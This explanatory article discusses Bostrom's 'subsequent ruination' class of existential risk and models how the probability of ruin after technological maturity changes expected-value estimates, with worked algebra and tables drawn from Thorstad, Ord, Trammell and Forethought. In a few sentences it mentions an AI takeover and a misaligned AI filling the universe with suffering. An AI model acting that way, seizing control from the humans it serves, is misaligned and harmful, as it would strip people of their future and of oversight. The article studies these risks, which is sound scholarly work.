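# Subsequent ruination: existential risk after technological maturity, and what it does to expected-value estimates

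## What subsequent ruination is

Subsequent ruination is a class of existential risk in which humanity develops nearly all possible technology and has good prospects at that point, but later loses them permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed it last of four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and gave it four short paragraphs.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy, drastically and permanently, its potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk makes possible. "Humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life in whatever form, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Descendants who could no longer interbreed with present humans would still count, as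 would minds running on computers. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing such changes might be an existential catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that the life should be sentient as well as intelligent, since replacement by a successor species is a loss unless that species keeps what made humans matter.

Technological maturity means having capabilities that allow close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization could presumably settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes and redesign human biology. It could also build computers powerful enough to run emulations of whole human brains or entirely artificial superintelligent minds. It need not have done any of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily. In *Deep Utopia*, a book about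 what would give life meaning in such a world, Bostrom (2024) adds that human nature would become entirely malleable.

A civilization reaches maturity in this sense early in its history. Nothing travels faster than light, so a newly mature civilization would hold one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Bostrom estimates that it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could ever attain. Subsequent ruination is the loss of what the civilization might still achieve after maturity, which is almost everything it might ever achieve.

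### The four classes

The 2013 scheme sorts catastrophes by where they fall in relation to technological maturity.

| Class | What happens | Forms that Bostrom distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery; a plateau below maturity; repeated collapse and recovery |
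| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unconsummated realization; ephemeral realization |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently | None |

"Dismally" means that only a small part of the attainable value can be realized, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this afterwards. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a rich and capable world of machine intelligences that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys it. An ephemeral realization starts out excellent but is bound to degenerate.

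An earlier scheme, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a shriek, a posthuman world attains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization drifts gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have almost vanished. The 2013 scheme uses a level of capability as its benchmark instead of a posthuman society. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to the 2002 paper. It traces that paper's picture of the future partly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their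 biological limits.

The old names also mixed up how fast a catastrophe runs with how far civilization has developed when it strikes. In 2002, Bostrom classed conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper only because a civilization spread over galaxies would take a long time to destroy. The 2013 scheme ignores speed and so puts the whimpers in different categories. It lists two of them, the erosion of values by evolutionary competition and a space race that burns up resources, as examples of ephemeral realization, and moves alien conquest to subsequent ruination. There was already a practical reason to separate evolutionary erosion from alien conquest. Bostrom had written in 2002 that near-term choices might decide whether civilization starts towards evolutionary erosion, but that the alien threat could safely be left to future generations because nobody can do anything about it now.

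### Where the boundaries run

A civilization might reach maturity as a dozen independent powers with no authority above them, and live splendidly for ten thousand years. But a power that spends on art and leisure falls behind those that spend everything on claiming new stars. No power can safely stop competing first, and it is too late to create a common authority under which they could all stop together. The art eventually disappears because of how the civilization was set up when it reached maturity, so this is an ephemeral realization. The powers lacked what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government and could contain a great variety of groups.

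Suppose another civilization has such an authority and the same ten thousand good years, but then destroys itself with a physics experiment it could have chosen not to run. Nothing in its founding made this necessary. This is subsequent ruination, because the civilization had good prospects until a later event ended them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is not sufficient because a civilization could settle every galaxy within reach, support good lives there for as long as usable energy lasts, and die out only when that energy is gone. Bostrom calls this an existential success, provided that humanity had by then realized a reasonably large part of its potential. Success depends on the share realized, and a civilization's age is a poor guide to that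 share. Computation can in principle use less energy in a colder universe, so the best plan might be to save nearly all energy until very late. A civilization that saved its energy for a trillion years and lost it just before using it would still have been ruined.

Subsequent ruination does not require anyone to die. A stronger alien power could permanently confine a technologically mature civilization of a hundred billion happy people to its home system and otherwise leave them in peace. They would go on living well for as long as their star and stored resources lasted. But if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, they would have lost nearly all their potential value, because the rest of the reachable universe would have held vastly more good lives.

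### A class that depends on values

Not everyone would call that last case a ruin. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of about the same size, with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people at any time, and notes that by ordinary moral intuition it already has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. On a view that puts a low upper bound on total value, the confined civilization has lost very little. People who agree on all the facts about it could therefore disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had taken place.

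Bostrom accepts that flawed realization and subsequent ruination have normative definitions, although descriptive criteria are enough to identify extinction and stagnation. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, but other cases require a value judgment. Some of these judgments are easy. Hardly anyone would deny that a small population barely surviving in misery in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused around it, had realized its potential very poorly.

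Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that defining existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value ties the field to utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. The objection has more force against subsequent ruination than against extinction, because extinction can be defined without mentioning value, while subsequent ruination depends on some idea of what "good prospects" are. Enslavement or universal destruction would qualify on nearly any view, but an estimate of the probability of subsequent ruination is incomplete until the estimator says which losses count.

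*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. Bostrom thought the sharp division plausible, because many sufficiently good civilizations might over time approach the best track. The paper counters with the example of a lasting dictator, who could make society almost anything from the best to the worst, and who might learn what is morally valuable and not care. The example shows that middling futures are possible, but not how common they would be. If they are at all common, the line between good and dismal setups becomes unclear. Suppose a civilization enters maturity on course for 30% of the attainable value. If that counts as a good setup, its later destruction is subsequent ruination. If it counts as dismal, the existential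 catastrophe had already happened, and the later destruction only removes the value that was left.

### Doomed from the start, or ruined later

The line between ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination is clear when decay is either certain or impossible at the founding, but most real foundings would presumably leave some chance of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raise the same difficulty about a totalitarian regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that the regime is an existential catastrophe, since it is just the kind of thing to avoid. But if humanity then escapes, it seems odd to have called the regime one, because the loss was not permanent. They say the problem arises because potential "isn't binary", and they propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of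 a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can be applied to the founding of a mature civilization. Suppose a lasting civilization has value 1, a decayed one has value 0, and the expected value just before the founding is 0.5. If the founding leaves a 60% chance of later decay, the expected value falls to 0.4. This loss of a fifth is regrettable but not a catastrophe. If decay then comes, it removes the remaining 0.4, and this is subsequent ruination. If the founding instead leaves a 99% chance of decay, the expected value falls to 0.01. This loss of 98% makes the founding itself a catastrophe, a flawed realization. If decay follows, it is a second catastrophe, just as they count two when humanity enters the totalitarian regime and later loses its last hope of escape.

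So the line can be drawn, but only by choosing a threshold. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90%, and that 50% would also be reasonable. With the numbers above, a 50% threshold makes the founding a catastrophe once the chance of decay passes 75%, and a 90% threshold does so only past 95%. A founding with a chance of decay between 75% and 95% is therefore a catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

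The definition also depends on what kind of chance is meant. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, then the probability of the actual future, given the exact state of the world, is always 1. Every civilization that ever decayed was in that sense doomed from the start, so none would count as a case of subsequent ruination. Greaves considers two kinds of probability that avoid this problem. One is the probability that the available evidence supports. The other is chance at a coarser level of description, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads, whatever the microphysics. A civilization can have good prospects and then lose them under either interpretation.

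Hidden flaws are easier to classify than one might expect. In a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship has made itself permanent and only its inner circle knows. She is inclined to place the catastrophe at the takeover rather than on the day the public finds out. By the same reasoning, a civilization that discovers a fatal flaw in its constitution after a million years was an ephemeral realization all along, rather than one ruined at the time of the discovery.

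A small, steady risk is harder to classify. Suppose a mature civilization has no identifiable flaw, only a one-in-a-million chance of ruin each century. Over ten billion years ruin is practically certain, and on average it comes after a hundred million years, long before the civilization could gather 1% of the resources within its reach. One might say it was doomed from its founding, although the word "irremediably" leaves room to deny this if later generations could feasibly have lowered the risk. But whether they could have done so is a weak test. Greaves rejects measuring humanity's potential by what it would achieve if it followed the best possible course, because a locked-in dictatorship is a catastrophe exactly when nobody expects it to follow that course. By the same reasoning, a civilization that could reduce its risk but almost certainly never will seems to count as doomed.

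The choice of threshold changes the ruination probability, *q*, which is the probability of subsequent ruination given that humanity avoids the first three classes. Suppose that half of the possible foundings are sturdy, with a 2% chance of later decay, and half are fragile, with an 80% chance. If the fragile ones count as good setups, *q* is 41%. If they count as flawed, *q* is 2% and most of the danger falls under flawed realization, even though the world is the same in both cases. A low *q* is therefore reassuring only together with a statement of how good a setup had to be to count as good.

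### Why Bostrom included it

Bostrom includes subsequent ruination "for completeness", but holds that for practical purposes we need not worry about it. His reason is that we cannot now affect what happens after technological maturity, except by making sure that humanity reaches it, and in a way that offers the best possible prospects. That exception is broad, because it covers everything about how humanity reaches maturity that might make later ruin more or less likely. Bostrom claims that we exert all such influence by avoiding the other three classes of existential risk, so subsequent ruination needs no separate effort.

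The other claim is that we still need to know how likely subsequent ruination is. The value of preventing an earlier catastrophe depends on what humanity would do if it survived, and so on how likely it is to be ruined later. If ruin were nearly certain soon after maturity, reaching maturity safely would be worth far less than the size of the reachable universe suggests.

Bostrom gives no figure. He writes that the probability might be low, and is perhaps extremely low if humanity gets the setup right, and he offers these reasons:

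- Once there are many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster confined to one planet cannot destroy all of humanity.
- Once humanity has safely reached maturity, fewer potentially dangerous technologies remain to be discovered.
- A mature civilization would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it would foresee dangers better and could act against a great range of them.
- If a mature civilization without a singleton must degenerate, then one that has avoided flawed realization can solve problems of global coordination.

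The last of these rests on the classification itself, which counts mature civilizations whose inability to coordinate is fatal as cases of flawed realization, so *q* does not cover them. This gives no reason to expect that a mature civilization will be able to coordinate. The other three are claims about the world, mostly about accidents and dangers that a civilization creates itself. Bostrom thought the main source of the remaining risk might well be an encounter with intelligent adversaries from outside, such as extraterrestrials or, if our world is a computer simulation, the beings who run it.

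## How the probability of later ruin enters an expected-value estimate

The way *q* affects the value of getting past the earlier risks takes a few lines of algebra, with these quantities:

- *p* is the probability that humanity avoids the first three classes of existential risk, and so reaches maturity with good prospects.
- *q* is the ruination probability, as before.
- *V* is the value of a future that nothing ruins.
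- *u* is the fraction of *V* that a ruined future contains on average, counting what the civilization achieved before the ruin and whatever exists afterwards.
- *W* is the average value of the future if humanity fails to avoid the first three classes.

A civilization that reaches maturity in good order has a probability of 1 − *q* of realizing *V*. Otherwise it realizes *uV* on average. The expected value of reaching good maturity, *M*, is therefore

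*M* = (1 − *q*)*V* + *quV* = *V*[(1 − *q*) + *qu*].

Nobody yet knows whether humanity will get that far, so the expected value of the whole future is *pM* + (1 − *p*)*W*. If an action raises *p* by a small amount *d* and leaves everything else alone, the first term grows by *dM* and the second shrinks by *dW*. The gain is

*d*(*M* − *W*).

It sometimes helps to write *M* as *V*[1 − *q*(1 − *u*)], where *q*(1 − *u*) is the share of *V* that a civilization with good prospects should expect to lose to ruin.

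### A worked example with Bostrom's figures

In his most cautious estimate of the size of the future, Bostrom assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. He concludes that this reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

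His other estimates are far larger. He estimates that biological humans could live at least 10³⁴ life-years in the accessible universe. If most future minds run on computers, his estimate rises to at least 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

The table shows the gain from an action that raises *p* by 10⁻⁸, first with the smallest of these figures as *V* and then with the largest, with *u* and *W* set to zero.

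| Ruination probability *q* | Lives gained if *V* is 10¹⁶ | Lives gained if *V* is 10⁵² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.99 | 10⁶ | 10⁴² |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10³⁸ |

A 50% chance of ruin halves the gain, and someone who would act to save a hundred million lives would presumably also act to save fifty million. A 99% chance of ruin still leaves a million lives. The estimate becomes small only when *q* is extremely close to 1. With the larger figure, the gain can remain large even then, because the chance of escaping ruin would have to be 10⁻⁴² before the gain fell to 100 lives.

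So the argument over *q* is mostly about the order of magnitude of 1 − *q*. An astronomical estimate changes little if *q* is 50% rather than 10%, but a great deal if it is 99.9999% rather than 99%. It is also hard to justify a figure as high as 99.9999%. Someone who thinks ruin is practically certain, but gives a 1% chance to a theory on which *q* is 50%, should put the overall chance of escape at about 0.5%, which is thousands of times higher than one in a million.

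The value of a 10⁻⁸ increase depends on which probability it applies to. The probability of escaping all four classes of existential risk is *p*(1 − *q*). An action that raises this probability by 10⁻⁸ gains 10⁸ lives whatever *q* is. But if *q* is 0.99, the action has to raise *p* by 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as much, to have that effect. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's sentence, which he considers misleading though not strictly false. The multiplication works only for a cut in cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the whole billion years, while people alive now can mostly affect the risk in nearby centuries. Even a one in 10⁸ chance of lasting the full ten million centuries requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

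### When the ruin comes

The table gives a ruined future a value of zero. The size of this error depends on when the ruin happens. In the Earth-bound case, value builds up evenly over the billion years, so *u* is 0.5 if ruin comes halfway through and 0.001 if it comes after a million years.

A civilization that spreads through space gets most of its value late. Bostrom thinks it needs billions of years to reach 1% of its attainable resources. If ruin comes before then, it has held less than 1% of those resources, and only for a short part of the time available, so its *u* is well below 0.01.

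In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which Thorstad describes, settlers spread from Earth in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and every settled star yields value for as long as humanity lasts. If stars are evenly spaced, the number settled grows with the cube of the time elapsed, and the total value grows with the fourth power. Ruin halfway through the expansion would therefore leave a sixteenth of the value that the whole would have yielded, and ruin a tenth of the way through would leave one ten-thousandth.

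This is why people often round *u* down to zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) does so explicitly. It defines long-run survival as lasting something like a billion years, and assigns roughly no value to futures that survive this century but end before then. The rounding is reasonable for early ruin but can badly overstate the loss from late ruin, so an estimate of *q* is of little use without an estimate of when ruin would come. A civilization with a 90% chance of ruin, coming on average after it has realized nine tenths of its potential, has an expected loss of 9% of *V*. That is less than the 10% expected loss of a civilization with a 10% chance of immediate ruin.

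When *q* is practically 1, only *u* remains. Thorstad recalculates Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives with a constant extinction risk per century and gets about 10¹¹ lives at a risk of 1%, and 4 × 10⁹ at 20%. He counts the risk from the present century onwards, so his figures combine early and late dangers. But if a mature civilization on Earth faced the same 1% risk per century, it would last an average of a hundred centuries out of a possible ten million, and *u* would be about 10⁻⁵. Raising *p* by 10⁻⁸ would then add about 1,000 lives before ruin.

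### Ruin that is worse than extinction

If a conqueror keeps a population alive in misery, and the misery outweighs the good that came before, *u* is negative. *M* is then zero when *q* is 1/(1 − *u*). If a ruined future is on average as bad as an unruined one is good, *u* is −1, and good maturity is worth nothing once *q* reaches 50%. If a ruined future is nine times as bad as that, *q* only has to reach 10%. A moderate *q*, which had little effect in the table, can therefore reverse the sign of the estimate when *u* is negative.

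How negative *u* could be depends heavily on one's theory of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the whole solar system's resources sustain vast numbers of beings through long lives of excruciating suffering. Many people feel that making a utopia ten times larger would not make it nearly ten times better, but fewer would say that making an infernotopia ten times larger would not make it nearly ten times worse. On a theory that caps the good near the level of a pleasant, modest utopia but does not cap the bad, the worst use of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any probability of that outcome above about one in 10²² would make human survival bad in expectation. The paper presents this as a problem for such theories. If good and bad both grow in proportion to resources, and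 resources can produce as much of one as of the other, *u* cannot fall below about −1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, assess how likely bad states are by comparing the preferences future agents will have with those we would have after long reflection. The two sets might agree, be unrelated, or be exact opposites. Because the space of possible preferences is so large, agents who drift away from our values are much more likely to care about something unrelated than to want precisely what we abhor. They conclude that the expected value of space settlement is positive on most views that judge the world by the welfare of the beings in it, but not on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

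That conclusion concerns the average future, and a positive average does not show that *u* is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the bad outcomes to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. Indifference can be enough, for example if agents build huge numbers of sentient machines as tools without considering how the machines feel. A civilization with good prospects that loses control to such agents moves from the good futures in their average to the bad ones. They also find that later generations' ability to decide against settling space does little to make survival safe, since the agents who would do the most harm are the least likely to hold back. Kruus is more pessimistic about our ability to judge the future, arguing in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may be largely or completely ignorant of its long-term net value.

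### What would exist without humanity

The table also set *W* to zero, on the assumption that nothing of value happens if humanity fails early. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the universe may not stay empty. Other animals on Earth might evolve a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, or extraterrestrials might settle this region. Forethought considers a new civilization on Earth more likely than not if humans alone died out, and gives extraterrestrial settlement roughly even odds if no intelligent life from Earth settles the region first.

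A sizeable *W* makes the estimate much more sensitive to *q*. If *u* is zero and *W* is 30% of *V*, an action gains 0.7*dV* with no chance of later ruin. It gains 0.2*dV*, less than a third as much, when *q* is 50%, and nothing when *q* is 70%.

But this assumes that the successors are immune to ruin, for no obvious reason. If they face the same *q* as humanity would have, *W* shrinks in proportion to *M*, and the whole gain is again multiplied by 1 − *q*. The extra sensitivity comes only from dangers that threaten humanity more than they threaten its successors. A negative *W* makes the estimate less sensitive to later ruin. If an early failure would fill the universe with suffering, for instance under a misaligned AI, preventing it is worth a good deal even if the civilization it saves is certain to be ruined.

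### When *q* drops out

Two actions that only raise *p*, by *d*₁ and *d*₂, increase expected value by *d*₁(*M* − *W*) and *d*₂(*M* − *W*). As long as *M* exceeds *W*, the action with the larger *d* is better, and anyone choosing between them can ignore *q*.

Forethought extends this to actions that improve the future without making it more likely to happen. The paper assumes that we cannot affect the chance of surviving later centuries and that this chance is the same for every action under comparison. Dividing it out leaves the expected value of the future as the product of two factors: the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and how good the future is if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best feasible one. If the first is 80% and the second is 10%, adding one percentage point to the second does eight times as much good as adding one to the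 first. Halving the chance of later survival would halve both gains, so the ratio would still be eight.

The trick fails when one side of the comparison does not depend on the far future. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria, and another, by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost an expected 14 cents per life saved. Later ruin reduces the value of the asteroid work but not that of the bed nets. At face value, these figures make the asteroid work about 36,000 times as cost-effective, so *q* would have to exceed 0.99997 to reverse the order. The threshold is this high only because the original ratio is so large. If work on some other risk looked only five times as good as bed nets, a *q* of 0.8 would make the two equal.

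Cancellation also requires that both estimates use the same later risk. This assumption is easy to overlook when the estimates come from different people. In an example from *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling*, the difference between a background risk of 0.2% and one of 1.2% can outweigh a tenfold difference in how much risk an action removes.

### The worlds that an action saves

The estimate so far uses a single *q* for all the futures in which humanity reaches maturity in good condition. But an action saves only the futures in which it prevents a catastrophe, and these are not a random sample of the whole group.

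*Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) illustrates the difference with two hypotheses about human psychology. The first is that violence will keep declining until it disappears, and the second is that people will always be angry enough to start a world war now and then. A war that would end the world is much more likely on the second hypothesis, so whoever prevents one has probably saved a world that will keep having world wars. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world. Trammell adds that if the violent future would be worse than no future, the risk of war offers some protection, because a war could end the world before that future happens.

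In a similar example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and, if it survives, can expect to achieve 19% of the best feasible value. A badly run world has a 38% risk and can expect 1%. The average of the two expectations is 10%. But if an action has just averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expectation drops to 1.9%.

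The same example can include *q* if well-run worlds have a 10% chance of later ruin and badly run ones 90%. Across all the worlds that survive the early risk unaided, *q* is then 41%. For the worlds saved by an action that removes the same fraction of the early risk everywhere, it is 86%. Their chance of escaping later ruin is 14% instead of 59%, so the action is worth about a quarter of what the average *q* suggests. For the worlds saved by asteroid defence, *q* would still be 41%. War prevention and asteroid defence therefore need different values of *q* even though both only raise *p*, which undoes part of the cancellation above.

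Readers of Trammell's post questioned the strength of this correlation, objecting that many catastrophes would be accidents, from which we learn little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that work against accidental nuclear war might differ little from deflecting asteroids in this respect. Another reader argued that behaviour depends so much on circumstances that a near-disaster now is weak evidence about people in the distant future. The correlation can also run the other way. Forethought gives the example that computers could be used far more efficiently than anyone now knows how to use them. This would make an AI takeover more likely, but it would also let a surviving civilization produce more value from the same hardware. Forethought considers this the weaker effect.

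There is another reason to expect a weaker correlation for *q* than for the general quality of the future. A world that escapes one catastrophe counts towards *d* only if it also gets through its other early dangers and then sets itself up well at maturity. A badly run world will seldom manage this unless it improves, so most of those that do will have a lower chance of later ruin than their past suggests. A flaw could still survive this selection if it does no harm until after maturity, or if a civilization can live with it for a long time. Trammell's recurring wars might be an example, if a civilization can survive many of them before one ruins it.

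### The maxipok rule

Bostrom condensed the case for reducing existential risk into a rule of thumb called maxipok. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A mature civilization that later comes to ruin has not had an OK outcome, so the probability to maximize is *p*(1 − *q*), and the rule as worded already accounts for later ruin.

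The next step omits *q* when someone estimates how much an action would reduce risk this century and multiplies that reduction by the size of the whole future. The result, *dV*, is the correct gain if early failure leaves nothing of value and later ruin either never happens or comes too late to matter. Someone who claims only that the gain is enormous can make weaker assumptions. They need to assume that *q* is not extremely close to 1 for the worlds they would save, and that ruin is not so bad that *M* falls to *W* or below.

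The estimates also depend on *V* being as large as claimed. Bostrom's figures describe how many lives the available resources could support, but a civilization that escapes ruin might use few of those resources. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. Because it is based on present birth rates, the projection has little bearing on a civilization that could create minds on computers, but it does show that *V* depends on what people choose to do as well as on how long they last.

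*Beyond Existential Risk* separates these two routes to a better future. An action's total gain is the sum of two parts. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The second is the change in that value, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe. Following Maxipok means focusing only on the first part, which is safe if futures divide as sharply into very good and very bad ones as Bostrom supposed.

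A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, thinks Bostrom needed only the weaker claim that most things that could permanently keep civilization from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value. That is close enough for calculating *M*, because with *q* at 50%, raising *u* from zero to 0.1 only raises *M* from 0.5*V* to 0.55*V*.

The paper's counterexample to maxipok is a choice about world government. In it, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also be somewhat authoritarian and uniform, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. Maxipok favours the government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95 of what a free and safe world would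 be worth. These figures assume that the government has no effect on later ruin. If it also reduced *q* from 50% to 45%, the expected value would be about 0.52 with the government and 0.50 without it, so the option maxipok favours would be the better one.

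## Constant risk per century and the time of perils

The ruination probability *q* covers everything that might happen to a mature civilization over what could be billions of years. People who model long-run survival usually work with shorter periods. They estimate a hazard rate, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century if humanity has survived until then. If the hazard rate has the same value *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *T* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᵀ. For a civilization that could last *T* centuries after maturity, this gives

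*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ.

A constant hazard rate also determines when ruin is likely to come, which *q* alone does not. At a one-in-a-million risk per century, a civilization that could last a billion years on Earth has a *q* of 99.995%, but its expected value is still a tenth of *V*. If ruin always came immediately, a *q* of 90% would give the same expected value.

### The Simple Model

Toby Ord (2014) proposed a simple model of this kind in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* and found that reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value in it. Sittler (2018), who now uses the name Adamczewski, worked through the model at greater length in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad (2023) extended it in *High risk, low reward* and named it the Simple Model.

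The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The present century therefore contributes *v*(1 − *r*) in expectation, the next one *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on without end. The sum is finite:

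*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the entire future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets *v* for the century itself and then has a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which makes *v*/*r* altogether. The action is therefore worth

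*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk per century is constant, the value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries. Both reductions are worth half a century. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

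Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, which, with eight billion people alive, is about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Thorstad argues against what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available options for reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Many who accept the thesis also think the risk is very high. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. In the Simple Model, the thesis is false, and such pessimism makes no difference to the case for reducing the risk, although one would expect it to strengthen that case.

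The conflict with Bostrom's figures comes from the assumed length of the future. His most cautious estimate assumes a future of ten million centuries, while a constant 20% risk per century gives an expected future of four centuries.

A constant hazard rate works like the discount rates that economists apply to future benefits. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. Thorstad points out that people who think the risk is high can therefore give the far future little weight without claiming that benefits matter less merely because they come later, which many philosophers reject.

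The formula *fv* gives the value of a cut in risk but not how hard it is to achieve. Sittler defends measuring cuts as fractions by arguing that each percentage point is harder to remove when few are left. Halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much stronger surveillance, whatever the starting level. But a pessimist could reply that a large and neglected risk can be reduced more cheaply, so the same budget achieves a larger *f*. High risk would then favour mitigation after all.

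### Changing the assumptions

Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the thesis. One is to measure the cut in absolute terms, from *r* to *r* − *f*, instead of as a share of the existing risk. The cut is then worth *fv*/*r*, which weakens the pessimist's case further because the value falls as the risk rises. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. Since nobody can remove more risk than there is, such a cut is still worth at most *v*.

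Another option is to let later centuries be worth more than this one. An action that reduces only this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. All later value depends on surviving this century, so the gain is the value of the whole future multiplied by *fr*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the gain is one fortieth of that value.

In the table, value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, its square or its cube. In the last row, value stays constant, but the cut applies to every century at once.

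| Assumption | Value of the future | Value of the cut | With *f* = 10%, *r* = 20% | With *f* = 10%, *r* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* | *fv* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*² | *fv*/*r* | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | *v*(1 − *r*)(2 − *r*)/*r*³ | *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | *v*(1 − *r*)(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*⁴ | *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ | 60.5*v* | 7.5 × 10⁷*v* |
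| Cut in all centuries | *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* | [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r* | 0.56*v* | 56*v* |

If the value of each century grows over time, the cut in risk is worth more, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. Under quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% per century as at 20%. Cubic growth would fit a civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that a civilization would expand so single-mindedly, and he notes that the expansion would have to begin soon to matter much, since at 20% risk per century humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. He also considers exponential growth, which can make the sum infinite, but finds it implausible over such periods. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

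These curves all climb gradually from the value of the present century, but value might rise more abruptly as a civilization approaches technological maturity. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* also models logistic growth, in which value rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. A steep rise can make reducing risk much more valuable, even at a constant risk of 20% per century. Suppose that value stays at *v* for ten centuries and is a million times higher in every century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 11,000*v*. If the jump comes after fifty centuries instead, the cut is worth about 1.5*v*. A high constant risk therefore refutes the astronomical value thesis only if the jump in value is modest or comes late.

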